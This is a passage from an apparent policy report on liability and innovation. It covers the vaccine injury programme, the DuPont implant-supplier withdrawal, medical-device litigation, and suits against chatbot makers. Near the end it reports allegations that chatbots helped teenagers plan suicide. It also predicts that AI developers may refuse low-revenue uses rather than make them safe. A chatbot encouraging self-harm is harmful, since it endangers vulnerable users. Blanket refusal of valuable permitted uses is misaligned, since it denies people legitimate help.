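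### How an injured person gets paid

Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act in November 1986, and the compensation programme it created opened in October 1988. Someone who believes that a vaccine injured them or their child must file a petition against the Secretary of Health and Human Services before suing the manufacturer. Specialist judges called special masters decide the claim in the US Court of Federal Claims. The claimant does not have to prove that the company was careless or that the vaccine was defective.

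Claimants must show that the vaccine caused the injury, but an official table makes this easier for some of them. It lists injuries for each vaccine and the period within which each must appear. If a claimant's injury matches the table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. Other claimants must prove causation. The table listed 47 possible injuries in March 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *RFK Allies Petition to Add More Than 300 Injuries* (2026).

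Successful claimants receive their medical costs, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. Death payments are also limited to $250,000. The programme usually pays the claimant's lawyer even if the claim fails. Bloomberg Government's *New US Vaccine Guidance for Kids Raises Risk for Injury Program* reports that more than 28,000 petitions have been filed since 1988, that the programme has decided about 25,000 of them, and that compensation has totalled about $5.4 billion.

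Claimants who accept an award give up the right to sue. Those who reject the decision can sue the manufacturer, but they cannot recover damages for side effects that were unavoidable in a properly made vaccine with proper warnings. They also cannot sue over the company's failure to warn patients directly, since warning their doctors is enough.

Under the 1986 shield, a family can still sue over a contaminated batch of vaccine once their claim has been through the compensation programme. Critics sometimes exaggerate how much the shield rules out. For example, *America's War on Medical Freedom* (Malone, 2026) contrasts vaccines with animal feed because a farmer can sue a mill that sells a contaminated batch.

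A family cannot sue on the ground that the company should have designed a safer vaccine. The parents of a girl who had seizures after a DTP dose tried this in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth*, and in 2011 the Supreme Court held that the Act bars all such claims. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that this would leave nobody to make sure manufacturers kept their designs up to date, because the FDA does not require the safest available design before it approves a vaccine. Beech's long refusal to fix the Bonanza's tail suggests that the danger is real.

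A tax on each dose pays for the programme. At first the rate depended on the vaccine's risk, so it was $4.56 for DTP but only 6 cents for DT. Like strict liability, this tax put the expected cost of injuries into the price. But every company selling the same type of vaccine paid the same rate, so the tax gave none of them a reason to make its own version safer. Since 1998 the rate has been 75 cents for each disease that a vaccine covers, regardless of the vaccine's risk.

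### What happened to prices and safety

Philipson and colleagues extended Manning's comparison of DTP and DT to 1995. The price of DTP, including the tax, fell 64%, from $21.26 in 1987 to $7.73, while the price of DT rose slightly. This is good evidence that the shield made the vaccine cheaper, although it comes from a single pair of products.

They also estimated what the lower price was worth to society. If z is the fall in price and ε measures how strongly demand responds to price, their formula for the proportional gain is

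(1 − z)^(1 − ε) − 1.

With z = 0.64 and ε = 1.25, this comes to 29%, which is probably too high. The value of ε comes from studies of drugs that lost their patents. But every state requires children to have the DTP vaccines before they attend school, so parents will not buy many more doses when the price falls.

Their argument about safety starts from the usual model, in which a shield leads a company to take fewer precautions. The FDA changes this because it sets a minimum level of safety. If the minimum is higher than the level that lawsuits alone would produce, the company provides exactly the minimum with or without a shield, and lawsuits raise the price without improving safety. If the minimum is lower, a shield reduces both price and safety, and society may gain or lose.

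Philipson and colleagues think the FDA's minimum is usually the higher of the two, since companies seldom run more clinical trials than the agency demands. They report no sign that vaccines became less safe under the shield, but this is weak evidence because they did not compare injury rates before and after 1988. A company's conduct after approval also matters, since it may then learn of side effects too rare to show up in a trial. Philipson and colleagues accept that a shield may reduce safety if lawsuits make up for poor FDA enforcement.

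The later history of DTP is somewhat reassuring. The shield did not stop manufacturers from improving the vaccine that had caused them the most trouble, and by the mid-1990s a safer version, DTaP, had replaced it. But years of lawsuits and bad publicity had also made the need for a better vaccine obvious, and nobody knows how quickly it would have arrived if the suits had continued.

### Which vaccines companies tested

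The best-known study of innovation under the Act, the economist Amy Finkelstein's *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004), examines three policies that made vaccines more profitable, only one of which was the shield. The other two gave manufacturers reason to expect more customers but did not change their liability. In 1991 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, began to pay the full cost of flu vaccination.

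Finkelstein counted the new clinical trials, which are tests in humans, that companies began each year from 1983 to 1999. The diseases fell into six groups that one of the policies affected and 26 that none did. The study is another difference-in-differences comparison:

trials = (a constant for the disease) + (a constant for the year) + β × (1 if the policy is in force, otherwise 0) + error.

The yearly constants account for the general growth in vaccine research during the period, so β is the number of extra trials associated with a policy. The estimate was 1.2 to 1.3 extra trials a year for each affected disease. These diseases had averaged 0.5 trials a year before any of the policies, so Finkelstein describes a 2.5-fold increase. Policies in force for seven years or more were also associated with 0.3 to 0.4 more approved vaccines a year.

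This result is an average over all three policies, though people often cite it as evidence for liability shields. The counts for each disease suggest that the shield's effect was much less even.

| Disease | Policy | New trials a year, 1983–86 | New trials a year, 1996–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whooping cough | Shield | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| Diphtheria and tetanus | Shield | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| Measles, mumps and rubella | Shield | 0.25 | 0.25 |
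| Polio | Shield | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Hepatitis B | CDC recommendation | 1.25 | 3.25 |
| Flu | Medicare coverage | 0 | 3 |
| Average of the 26 unaffected diseases | None | 0.09 | 0.6 |

Trials for MMR and polio vaccines grew by less than the average for diseases that no policy affected. *Health Policy and Technological Change* (Finkelstein 2003), an earlier version of the study, also found no evidence of a response to the shield for either vaccine.

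The increase in diphtheria and tetanus trials is hard to credit directly to the shield, because these vaccines had hardly any liability to remove. Finkelstein counted a trial of a combined vaccine once for each disease it covered, so many of these were probably trials of new whooping-cough combinations. Whooping cough is therefore the only clear success. Its vaccine had drawn the most notorious lawsuits and had the most room for improvement. MMR's tax, $4.44, was nearly as high as DTP's, but good MMR vaccines already existed. Relief from liability seems to have encouraged new products only where a better vaccine was feasible.

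Finkelstein found no detectable increase in animal tests or patent applications, which come earlier in research, but there may have been one. The estimate for animal tests is 0.1 extra per disease per year, but the margin of error includes an increase of about 0.45, which would have roughly doubled the average. Still, the speed of the response suggests that companies were mostly using ideas they had already developed, as Unison did with its electronic ignition.

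Established vaccine makers started almost all of the extra trials in the first three years. After seven years, companies with no vaccine on the market accounted for more of them. That is encouraging for entrants, though this result also reflects the combined effect of all three policies.

More trials are not always good for society. Finkelstein judged that most of the research the shield encouraged was probably wasteful, because companies were competing for markets that good vaccines already served. The waste came to about $20 million a year for each disease. Even a slight rise in vaccination would be worth far more than that, so the shield could easily have been worthwhile for keeping existing vaccines available. The flu policy encouraged more useful research because the existing vaccine was only 58% effective, and Finkelstein valued the resulting innovation at between $4.3 billion and $9.5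 billion a year.

### Liability relief compared with guaranteed demand

Kim and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the liability shield from those of expanded Medicare coverage. Using data for 1980 to 1995, they compared four vaccines that gained the shield with others that they classed as unaffected. They made a separate comparison for the vaccines that Medicare expanded its coverage of, hepatitis B in 1984 and flu in 1993.

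The shield was associated with about 4 million extra doses a year of each vaccine, mostly after the first two years. It had no statistically detectable effect on prices or clinical trials. Medicare coverage was associated with up to 20 million extra doses and about three extra trials a year. Kim and colleagues conclude that policies that raise demand can have three to six times the effect of a shield.

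That ratio is less reliable than it looks. The comparison group includes separate vaccines against measles, mumps and rubella, which the programme also covered, according to the tax rates that Philipson and colleagues list. The comparison understates the shield's effect if the shield helped both groups, but overstates it if doctors were switching from the separate vaccines to the combined one.

The 20 million doses are also a doubtful measure of what Medicare achieved. Finkelstein found that flu vaccination among older people had been rising just as quickly before 1993, and that Medicare coverage probably made little difference to vaccination rates. Both figures are in doses rather than percentages, so they partly reflect the size of each market.

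The finding on clinical trials differs from Finkelstein's partly because the two studies counted trials differently. Kim and colleagues did not count trials of combined vaccines toward the individual diseases, which excludes much of the trial activity for whooping cough. Neither method is clearly wrong, but a result that depends so heavily on one family of vaccines cannot support a general claim that liability shields produce innovation.

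The case for guaranteed demand is stronger, mainly because the sums are large and predictable. The hepatitis B recommendation added an estimated $518 million a year in sales. Finkelstein calculated that companies spend about 6 cents more on research for each extra dollar of expected annual revenue. There was no equivalent calculation for the shield because there was too little evidence of how much it had cut liability costs.

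For newer vaccines, the effect of the shield is almost impossible to separate from the effect of a larger market, because the same decision produces both. When the CDC recommends a vaccine for routine use in children, doctors and public programmes generally follow, which creates a market. The law also requires the government to add the vaccine to the compensation programme, which gives the manufacturer the shield (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

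### The Lyme vaccine that had neither

LYMErix, SmithKline Beecham's Lyme disease vaccine, is the usual example of what happens without a shield. The FDA approved it in 1998, and it prevented 76% of cases. The CDC did not recommend it for routine use, so the programme did not cover it. In 1999 a law firm filed a class action on behalf of 121 people who said it had harmed them, most often by causing arthritis.

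The FDA reviewed the evidence in 2001 and found no proof that the Lyme disease vaccine was dangerous. The company withdrew it in 2002 and settled the case a year later, paying $1 million in legal fees and nothing to the plaintiffs. Reason blames the lawyers for the loss of the vaccine and notes that reported cases of the disease have since quadrupled.

Lawsuits probably contributed to LYMErix's withdrawal, particularly by frightening patients. But the company said it withdrew the vaccine because of low demand, which is believable for a product without a routine recommendation. A $1 million settlement alone would not drive a large drug company out of a profitable market. LYMErix lacked both the liability shield and the guaranteed customers, so we cannot tell from its failure which mattered more.

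### The 2026 fight over the shield

In February 2026 the Republican senators Rand Paul and Mike Lee introduced the *End the Vaccine Carveout Act* (2026) to restore manufacturers' liability. Representative Paul Gosar had introduced a House version in July 2025. The Senate bill would let people sue manufacturers, and the doctors and clinics that give vaccines, without going to the programme first. It would also repeal the restrictions behind the *Bruesewitz* ruling and end the separate emergency immunity for COVID-19 vaccines.

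The fund would remain as an alternative to suing. A person could pursue a lawsuit and a petition at the same time, but an award from one would end the other. Manufacturers would therefore lose most of the legal protection they were meant to get in return for the tax. People with strong cases could seek larger awards from juries. Buyers of vaccines would still pay the tax, and probably higher prices too.

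Supporters of the change say the shield makes companies careless. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. has argued that the programme removes their incentive to make vaccines safe, according to Axios' *RFK Jr. targets vaccine makers' federal liability protections* (2025). The theory partly supports this argument where the FDA's requirements are weak, but the replacement of DTP by a safer vaccine is evidence against it.

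Manufacturers reply that they might stop selling some vaccines, as KFF Health News' *Kennedy’s Anti-Vaccine Strategy Risks Forcing Shots Off Market, Manufacturers Warn* reports. They have an interest in saying so, but five companies now dominate the American market, so even one departure could cause a shortage. Lawsuits can also change a vaccine's economics quickly, as the price of DTP showed in the 1980s.

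In August 2026, the legislative tracker PolicySoup still listed the bill as awaiting action by the Senate health committee (*S. 3853 (119th) Political Perspectives*). The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

Kennedy can change the programme without Congress. In March 2026 the Informed Consent Action Network, an anti-vaccine group that supports him, asked him to add more than 300 injuries to the table and threatened to sue if he did not begin the process. Each addition would let more people collect compensation without proving that a vaccine had harmed them, and could drain the fund if vaccines do not cause the injury. The government could also remove vaccines from the programme. Renée Gentry, a lawyer who specialises in vaccine cases, told Bloomberg Government that this could do "a tremendous amount of damage" to people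 injured by those vaccines.

### From vaccines to AI models

The best argument for shielding vaccine makers is that, as in the earlier launch example, their product benefits people who don't pay for it, because a vaccinated child also protects others. Some AI models may have similar benefits, such as one that a developer gives away for medical research, but a travel agent's booking assistant mostly benefits the customers who pay for it. The argument therefore supports special treatment for particular uses of AI more than a shield for every frontier model.

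Vaccine injuries also happen to one person at a time. The average successful claim over a vaccine given since 1988 cost about $1.4 million, adjusted for inflation, according to Philipson and colleagues. The fund had a surplus of more than $4 billion in 2026, enough to pay thousands of such claims. The $10 billion power-grid disaster in the earlier example would cost more than twice that surplus and nearly twice what the programme has ever paid.

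The FDA's role is even harder to reproduce. The economic case for the shield depends on a regulator already requiring more safety than the threat of lawsuits would produce, and no regulator yet does this for frontier AI. Congress would first need to create a demanding approval process, and the regulator would need tests good enough to find the serious dangers.

A fund that pays victims without proof of fault would help some people who get nothing under negligence law. But the vaccine programme works partly because clinics record which vaccine each child received and when, and because doctors have decades of experience with the likely side effects. The hotel in the earlier example might never discover that an AI agent had damaged its database. Even if it did, officials would lack the records of past AI accidents needed to draw up a table of presumed injuries, and the petition to Kennedy suggests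 that people would fight fiercely over the table's contents.

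## What happens to innovation when liability rises?

Congress cut liability for small aircraft and vaccines, but economists have also studied the effects of rising lawsuits and insurance bills, mostly among manufacturers and medical device companies. Companies facing moderate liability tend to do more research, some of it aimed at safer products. The clearest damage to innovation came when patients sued companies that had supplied only a raw material. Those companies could not make the final product safer, so they stopped selling to its manufacturers.

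### Research spending across American manufacturing

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared large American manufacturers in the early 1980s. They measured liability costs by spending on liability insurance relative to sales, and innovation by research spending relative to sales and by new product launches. Higher liability costs went with more research at low and moderate levels, but with less research at very high levels. At the average level of liability, research spending was 15% higher than the estimates imply it would have been with no liability costs. The effect was stronger for research into products than for research into production methods, which makes sense because courts were increasingly considering whether products were defectively designed.

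Past the turning point, withdrawing a product or never launching it often becomes the best choice, as Viscusi (2012) explains in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* The drug company G. D. Searle was almost certainly past it with a contraceptive device that had annual sales of $11 million. Searle spent $1.5 million in one year successfully defending four lawsuits over the device, and Viscusi reports that the company dropped it. Legal costs of 14% of sales are unusual, but according to a research review published by FindLaw, ten industry groups were at or near the turning point in the mid-1980s. The review also describes a 1987 poll of 101 senior executives at the largest American companies. More than half said that liability had led them to add safety features, and more than half had increased research spending because of it. About a fifth had decided against launching new products.

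The upward part of the curve is weaker evidence than it looks, because research may raise liability costs rather than the other way round. Companies that launch novel products attract more lawsuits and pay more for insurance. Viscusi and Moore found that industries with rapid technological change or many patents had high liability costs relative to sales, and Viscusi accepts that cause and effect are hard to separate. Reverse causation could explain why research rises with liability at first, but not why it falls later.

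Insurance premiums also leave out what companies pay from their own funds. One estimate in the FindLaw survey is that these payments grew from 5% of companies' total liability costs in 1970 to 52% in 1979. A legislature therefore cannot use a turning point measured in premiums to determine how much liability is too much in another industry. The extra research also may not be worth its cost, because, as Viscusi points out, nobody knows whether customers would have paid for the added safety. Viscusi interprets the whole curve as a sign that courts treat new technology too harshly.

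The curve applies to AI only if a developer's liability resembles a regular business expense that it can compare with its sales. Claims over bad advice or leaked data may fit that description, but liability for a catastrophe does not, because the developer expects to pay nothing in most years and could lose everything in a single year.

### Safety and novelty in the same product

A developer might respond to liability by making its models safer but less inventive. *Product Liability, Multidimensional R&D and Innovation* (Lin and Zhang, 2019) models when this happens. In the model, a company chooses how safe and how novel to make a product, and higher liability always leads it to choose more safety. A safer product attracts more buyers, which increases the reward for novelty. But safety work may make novelty more expensive, for instance by ruling out promising designs.

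In the simplest version of the model, δ is a customer's uncompensated loss when the product fails, and σ measures how much extra safety adds to the cost of novelty. Higher liability makes the product more novel if σ is less than δ/2 and less novel if σ is greater. When σ is large enough, customers end up worse off because they lose more from the reduced novelty than they gain from the added safety.

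This favourable effect on demand depends on the customer being the person at risk. The travel agency in the earlier example would not pay more for a model because it was less likely to harm hotels. When only strangers are at risk, the δ/2 disappears, and liability increases novelty only if σ is negative, that is, if safety work makes novelty cheaper. This is possible in AI, where training models on people's ratings of their answers made chatbots both less harmful and more useful. Filters that block whole subjects, by contrast, make chatbots less useful. The economic model also does not cover the possibility that liability makes the product not worth developing, so it applies only to the part of Viscusi and Moore's range below the point where companies give up on the product.

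### Five cents' worth of polymer

In the 1980s, Vitek made the leading implant for the temporomandibular joint, which connects the jaw to the skull. The FDA approved the implant in 1983, and surgeons liked it. Several years later, they began to find that implants had broken up and patients had lost bone. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990, and patients started suing DuPont, which had made the polymer in the implants. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) uses these lawsuits to study how a supplier's liability affects its customers' inventions.

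According to Galasso and Luo's 2019 draft, the patients and their spouses filed 651 lawsuits in more than 40 states. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost over $40 million. Each implant contained five cents' worth of DuPont's polymer, and the company's total revenue from the implants was a few thousand dollars. To cover its legal costs, DuPont would have had to charge several thousand times as much for the polymer.

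For decades, DuPont sold polymers to medical companies with a warning that the materials were not made for medical use and that the buyer was responsible for judging their safety. It relied on long-standing legal doctrines that protect the supplier of a sound material from claims over a badly designed product. Those doctrines protected DuPont from damages, but not from the cost of defending itself.

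In January 1993 DuPont told its customers that it would stop supplying materials for permanent implants within about a year. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning had done the same in 1992, as women who blamed their illnesses on silicone breast implants sued the companies involved. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, citing fear of lawsuits as their main reason. Many of the others demanded that buyers promise to cover any legal costs and prove that they had the insurance or assets to do so. The shortage also affected companies that made neither jaw nor breast implants, such as makers of pacemakers and heart valves.

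The implant industry was vulnerable because small companies bought their materials from large ones. Vitek had too little money to pay damages, so its patients looked for someone who could. DuPont was rich, and it had almost nothing to gain from staying in the market, since polymer makers earned only about 0.005% as much from implants as from other industries. A customer's promise to cover DuPont's legal costs would not have helped much, because a company too poor to pay its victims is also too poor to keep that promise. DuPont also could not easily tell safe implants from dangerous ones, so it refused to supply careful companies as well as careless ones.

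In Galasso and Luo's model of this decision, a supplier has no production costs. At price p, implant makers buy 1 − p units, and all other industries buy θ(1 − p), where θ is greater than 1. Without liability, the supplier charges ½ in both markets and earns (1 + θ)/4. If each unit sold to implant makers creates an expected legal cost of l, the supplier's best price for them rises to (1 + l)/2, and the share of implant makers that can afford to develop a new product falls from ½ to (1 − l)/2. When l reaches 1, no price that an implant maker would pay covers the legal cost, so the supplier leaves that market and earns θ/4 from the other industries.

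If θ is 99, the supplier loses 1% of its profit by leaving, while the implant makers lose every project that needs the material. The supplier's own research continues almost as before, because the other 99% of its business still funds it.

### How much invention was lost

To measure the effect, Galasso and Luo sorted 46,645 American medical device patents, with application dates from 1985 to 1995, into 2,696 narrow technical classes. They used a program to identify implant patents by searching the text for words such as "implantable" and "prosthesis" along with types of device. They counted a class as an implant class if at least 80% of its patents concerned implants. They left out jaw and breast implants, because companies might have abandoned those for other reasons, and compared the remaining implant classes with other medical devices before and after 1990.

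Without the lawsuits, an implant class would have averaged an estimated 1.54 patents a year after 1990. The actual average was 0.98, or 36% lower. The two groups had followed similar trends before 1990, and the gap grew each year as more suppliers left. Polymer patenting showed no detectable change, even at DuPont.

The missing supplies are the most convincing explanation for this result, though perhaps not the only one. Patients could also have become afraid of implants, or implant makers could have feared being sued themselves. But foreign implant makers selling in the United States faced the same law and the same nervous patients, and differed in that they could more easily buy from foreign suppliers that were harder to sue. Patenting by American companies fell substantially more than patenting by foreign ones. Hospital records also showed no drop in implant operations.

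The size of the effect is less certain. The 36% is a shortfall from expected growth. Averages in the draft imply that patenting in implant classes rose from about 0.65 patents a year before 1990 to 0.98 afterwards, while in other classes it rose from about 1.2 to 2.1. Galasso and Luo's main estimate assumes that implant classes would otherwise have gained as many patents as the others. If we assume the same percentage growth instead, the shortfall is closer to 14%. However, several other statistical methods also showed a large negative effect, and applications to the FDA for the riskiest class of implants fell by about half relative to similar devices.

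The decline affected companies of every size. Relative to each group's average, it was about 21% for companies with fewer than five patents, 38% for those with more than 40, and 18% for the six largest. The six largest could probably offer suppliers better insurance or buy abroad. The number of patents fell among both the least cited and the most heavily cited, which tend to be the most valuable.

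Galasso and Luo put the value of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, based on pacemakers, heart catheters, and artificial knees and hips. This figure is a rough illustration and does not fully count the injuries that some of those devices would have caused, as Vitek's much-admired implant did.

### Congress protects the suppliers

Congress tried several times to fix the shortage as part of wider changes to product liability law. Opponents blocked bills in 1992 and 1994, and President Clinton vetoed another in 1996. A narrower law, the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, passed in August 1998. It leaves implant makers liable but protects companies that supply them with raw materials and components, as long as those suppliers take no part in designing, testing or producing the implants and their own materials are not defective.

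The most useful part of the Act is probably that suppliers can ask a court to dismiss them from a case early. DuPont won its trials, so it needed a way to avoid ten years of them rather than protection from damages. In the Act's first 18 years, suppliers invoked it in five cases and won them all.

Implant patenting by American companies began to recover soon after 1998, and within four or five years it had returned to its earlier level relative to other devices. It did not then rise above that level, which suggests that the missing inventions were lost rather than delayed. The Act probably explains only part of the recovery, because implant makers had also been finding new materials and offering suppliers better insurance.

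In AI, the companies most like DuPont are chipmakers and cloud providers. They sell a general-purpose input and usually cannot judge what a customer will do with it. If a small developer caused a disaster and went bankrupt, its victims might well sue the company that had rented it the computers. Suppliers would withdraw, as they did from implants, only if courts let such claims go far enough to be expensive and the suppliers earned too little from risky customers to justify the expense. The second condition is less likely to hold, because AI brings cloud companies far more than 0.005% of their revenue. They could still turn away the smallest developers and keep the big ones. A law like the 1998 Act would prevent this with little loss of safety, since a company that only rents out computers can do little to make a model safer.

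The same argument does not support exempting frontier developers, because a frontier model determines much of what the final product does, while DuPont's polymer was an inert ingredient in someone else's design.

### When patients sue the company that made the device

In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026), Galasso and Luo later studied lawsuits against the device makers themselves, using data on 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. In their summary, they count 37 mass litigations against 16 of those companies, with 215,483 individual cases. They used applications to the FDA to measure how often each company introduced new products in each category.

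During litigation, which lasted about seven years on average, defendants introduced new products in the affected category about 40% less often. Their competitors in that category also slowed down, but by less. Product introductions recovered soon after the litigation ended, and they did not decline in other categories, even those that used similar technology. Companies did not file fewer patents, so they apparently kept inventing but waited to sell the results.

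Companies facing lawsuits have several reasons to delay new products. Lawsuits use up money and executives' attention, and nobody knows what safety standard will emerge from them. Galasso and Luo's 2024 working paper also notes that a plaintiff's lawyer may use a redesigned product as evidence against the original, as Unison feared with its electronic ignition. The delay is perverse because the delayed products may be the safer ones.

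Devices introduced during and after litigation were safer than earlier ones, with fewer and less severe reports of harm. Companies also filed more patents on safety features. But lawsuits tend to follow the discovery of a real defect, and a company that finds one has reasons to fix it even if nobody sues. The defect might also explain some of the slowdown in new products.

An FDA reporting practice and a Supreme Court ruling help separate the effects of lawsuits from those of the defects behind them. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA kept reports of harm from 100 product categories in a database that it did not make public. Public access to such reports considerably affected whether people sued, for reasons partly unrelated to how dangerous a device was. In 2008, the Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that patients generally could not bring state-law claims over devices that had passed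 the FDA's strictest review. Lawsuits over those devices fell, and so did the associated loss of new products. Both comparisons support the finding that litigation itself delays new products, but neither shows how much of the improvement in safety came from litigation.

Whether the damage would stay as limited in AI depends on how far a developer can separate its products. A company that makes heart valves and artificial hips can hold back one and sell the other, but a frontier developer may sell a single model for everything. A lawsuit over the model's advice to teenagers could then delay a release for programmers and scientists too. The developer could avoid this delay by restricting the disputed use and releasing the model for other uses. AI models also change much faster than medical devices, so a seven-year case would end long after the developer had retired the model. A developer that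 introduced 40% fewer models over those seven years would probably no longer be at the frontier.

The study covers only established companies, so it cannot show how mass litigation affects entrants, such as a startup that has one product and no other category to fall back on.

### Liable doctors and frightened patients

Liability can also affect inventors through their customers, such as doctors, who choose which medical devices to use and can be sued when something goes wrong. In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Galasso and Luo examined states that had reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits, for instance by capping damages. Afterwards, inventors in those states patented significantly fewer medical devices than inventors elsewhere. The likely reason is that doctors are less interested in equipment that prevents injuries when they are less worried about being sued. Liability also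 makes doctors wary of risky new devices, but this effect seems to have been smaller.

The result is puzzling because device companies sell nationwide, and one state's law should affect only a small part of their market. It makes most sense if inventors get their ideas, or their first customers, from nearby doctors. Fewer device patents also do not necessarily mean more injuries. Viscusi cites a study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd which estimated that changes of this kind, including caps on damages for pain and suffering, prevented 24,000 accidental deaths over two decades. That estimate is weak evidence about any particular product because it comes from states' overall death rates outside traffic accidents, which depend on many things besides liability.

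For AI, the corresponding policy is to make deployers liable so that they demand safer models. This works only if deployers can tell which models are safer. Doctors have clinical trials and FDA reviews to guide them, but buyers of AI models have less information. That is why making the doctor liable did not improve accuracy in De Chiara and colleagues' model.

Publicity can have a similar effect without any change in the law. In a 2021 study, Galasso and Luo found that after the press reported accidents with CT scanners, innovation in the machines increased across the industry, particularly in features that reduce the risk from radiation. Lawsuits can also create such publicity. Research in the FindLaw survey found that bad publicity over safety reduced companies' share prices by more than the lawsuits or recalls cost. A scare of this kind would improve AI models only if developers knew how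 to fix the fault, as scanner makers did.

### Fixing the product or leaving the market

| Change in liability | Whose liability | Effect on the amount of innovation | Effect on its direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher costs in some industries than others, early 1980s | Manufacturers | More research at first, less at very high costs | More toward products than production methods |
| Lawsuits over jaw and breast implants, from 1990 | Material suppliers | Implant patents 36% below expectation; polymer patents unchanged | Away from implants, including the most valuable |
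| Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, 1998 (a reduction) | Material suppliers | Implant patents recovered within about five years | Back toward implants |
| Mass lawsuits over devices, 1995–2020 | Device makers | 40% fewer new products in the affected categories; patents unchanged | Toward safer devices |
| State limits on malpractice suits (a reduction) | Doctors | Fewer device patents | Probably away from devices that prevent injuries |
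| Press reports of CT scanner accidents | No change in the law | More innovation | Toward lower radiation risk |

The effect of liability on innovation depends heavily on what the liable party can do about the danger. Device makers could redesign their products, and doctors could choose safer ones, so their liability gave inventors a reason to work on safety. DuPont could only keep selling or stop. The amount at stake also matters, since Searle controlled the design of its contraceptive device and still stopped selling it.

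Frontier developers will probably respond to higher liability by making their models safer for some uses and refusing to serve others. They have good reason to improve a model's behaviour for the uses that bring in most of their revenue. When a use earns little and attracts lawsuits, refusing to serve it is cheaper than making it safe, even if it is valuable to the people who rely on it. The startups most exposed to such refusals are those that buy access to a frontier model to offer medical, legal or psychological advice.

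## Have lawsuits made AI companies spend more on safety?

Lawsuits have probably hastened some safety changes in consumer chatbots, but nobody has shown that they made AI companies spend more on safety overall. No study has yet isolated liability's effect on that spending, and developers do not publish comparable safety budgets. Families, regulators and the press put pressure on the big chatbot makers at about the same time, so there is no unaffected company to compare them with. The best evidence for now is the order of events.

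### The suits over chatbots

Megan Garcia brought the first prominent case in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. He had spent months talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users chat with invented characters. Garcia argued that the app had a defective design and that the company had failed to warn of its dangers. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let those claims proceed, but treated the app as a product only where a claim arose from defects in the app, not from the ideas expressed in the chats. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* presents the ruling as a sign that courts are becoming more willing to treat software as a product. A more cautious legal analysis carried by Mondaq says that the product question remained open.

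The case ended before anyone could appeal on that point. In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google, which had rehired the founders, agreed to settle (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). They also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The defendants did not publish the terms, so other developers cannot use the settlement to estimate what a similar death would cost them.

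The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT helped their son plan his suicide. OpenAI argues, among other defences, that Adam broke its terms of use, according to ThePrint. Many more families then sued, and a court had coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI by February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The group had grown to 33 by 1 December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One harm can also lead to several suits. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that a federal judge has refused to pause a case over a murder-suicide while a similar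 one continues in state court.

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would defeat the product liability claims. Google made a related argument in May 2026, when it asked a court to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide because product liability doesn't suit a chatbot's constantly changing answers, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). Winning this argument might not protect either company from liability. In K.G.M., a California case against social media companies, the court held that the platforms were not products, but the plaintiffs won on negligence, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

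### What the companies changed, and when

| Date | Change | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI announces stricter filters for minors and a reminder after an hour of use | Garcia sued the same week |
| December 2024 | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers and plans parental controls | Two Texas families sued |
| Early August 2025 | OpenAI adds reminders to take a break | The press had reported on users with delusions |
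| 26 August 2025 | OpenAI publishes plans for better crisis responses | The Raines sued the same day |
| Late August 2025 | Meta trains its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers | Reuters had exposed Meta's internal rules, and a senator had opened an investigation |
| September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls, with alerts if a teenager seems to be in distress | The Raine suit, a federal inquiry and a Senate hearing |
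| October 2025 | Character.AI announces that it will end open-ended chat for under-18s | More suits, the same inquiry, a new California law and a Senate bill |
| January 2026 | OpenAI begins estimating users' ages | OpenAI had announced the plan in September |
| February 2026 | OpenAI says it has changed its rules on telling the police about users | A mass shooting in Canada and demands from the Canadian government |

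OpenAI's parental controls are the best evidence that lawsuits influence AI companies. OpenAI promised the controls on 2 September 2025, a week after the Raines sued it and nine days before the Federal Trade Commission opened its inquiry into chatbots. But 44 state attorneys general had written to AI companies about children's safety the day before the suit, so official pressure had already begun.

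OpenAI's announcement of 26 August is weaker evidence that the suit increased safety spending than its date suggests. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes a blog post about safeguards that OpenAI hoped to improve, and planning such work takes more than a day. The suit may have affected when OpenAI published its plans and how quickly it carried them out.

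Character.AI made the most drastic change by ending open-ended chat for under-18s while keeping it for adults. It attributed the decision to news reports and questions from regulators, but a company defending itself in court has good reason not to credit the people suing it. The change also fits the pattern in medical devices, because Character.AI withdrew the feature from minors instead of finding a way to make it safe for them.

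Meta retrained its chatbots about two weeks after the Reuters story, which suggests that a company may not need an injury suit to act. However, Meta was already fighting thousands of suits over social media, and its lawyers could easily have foreseen suits over its chatbots.

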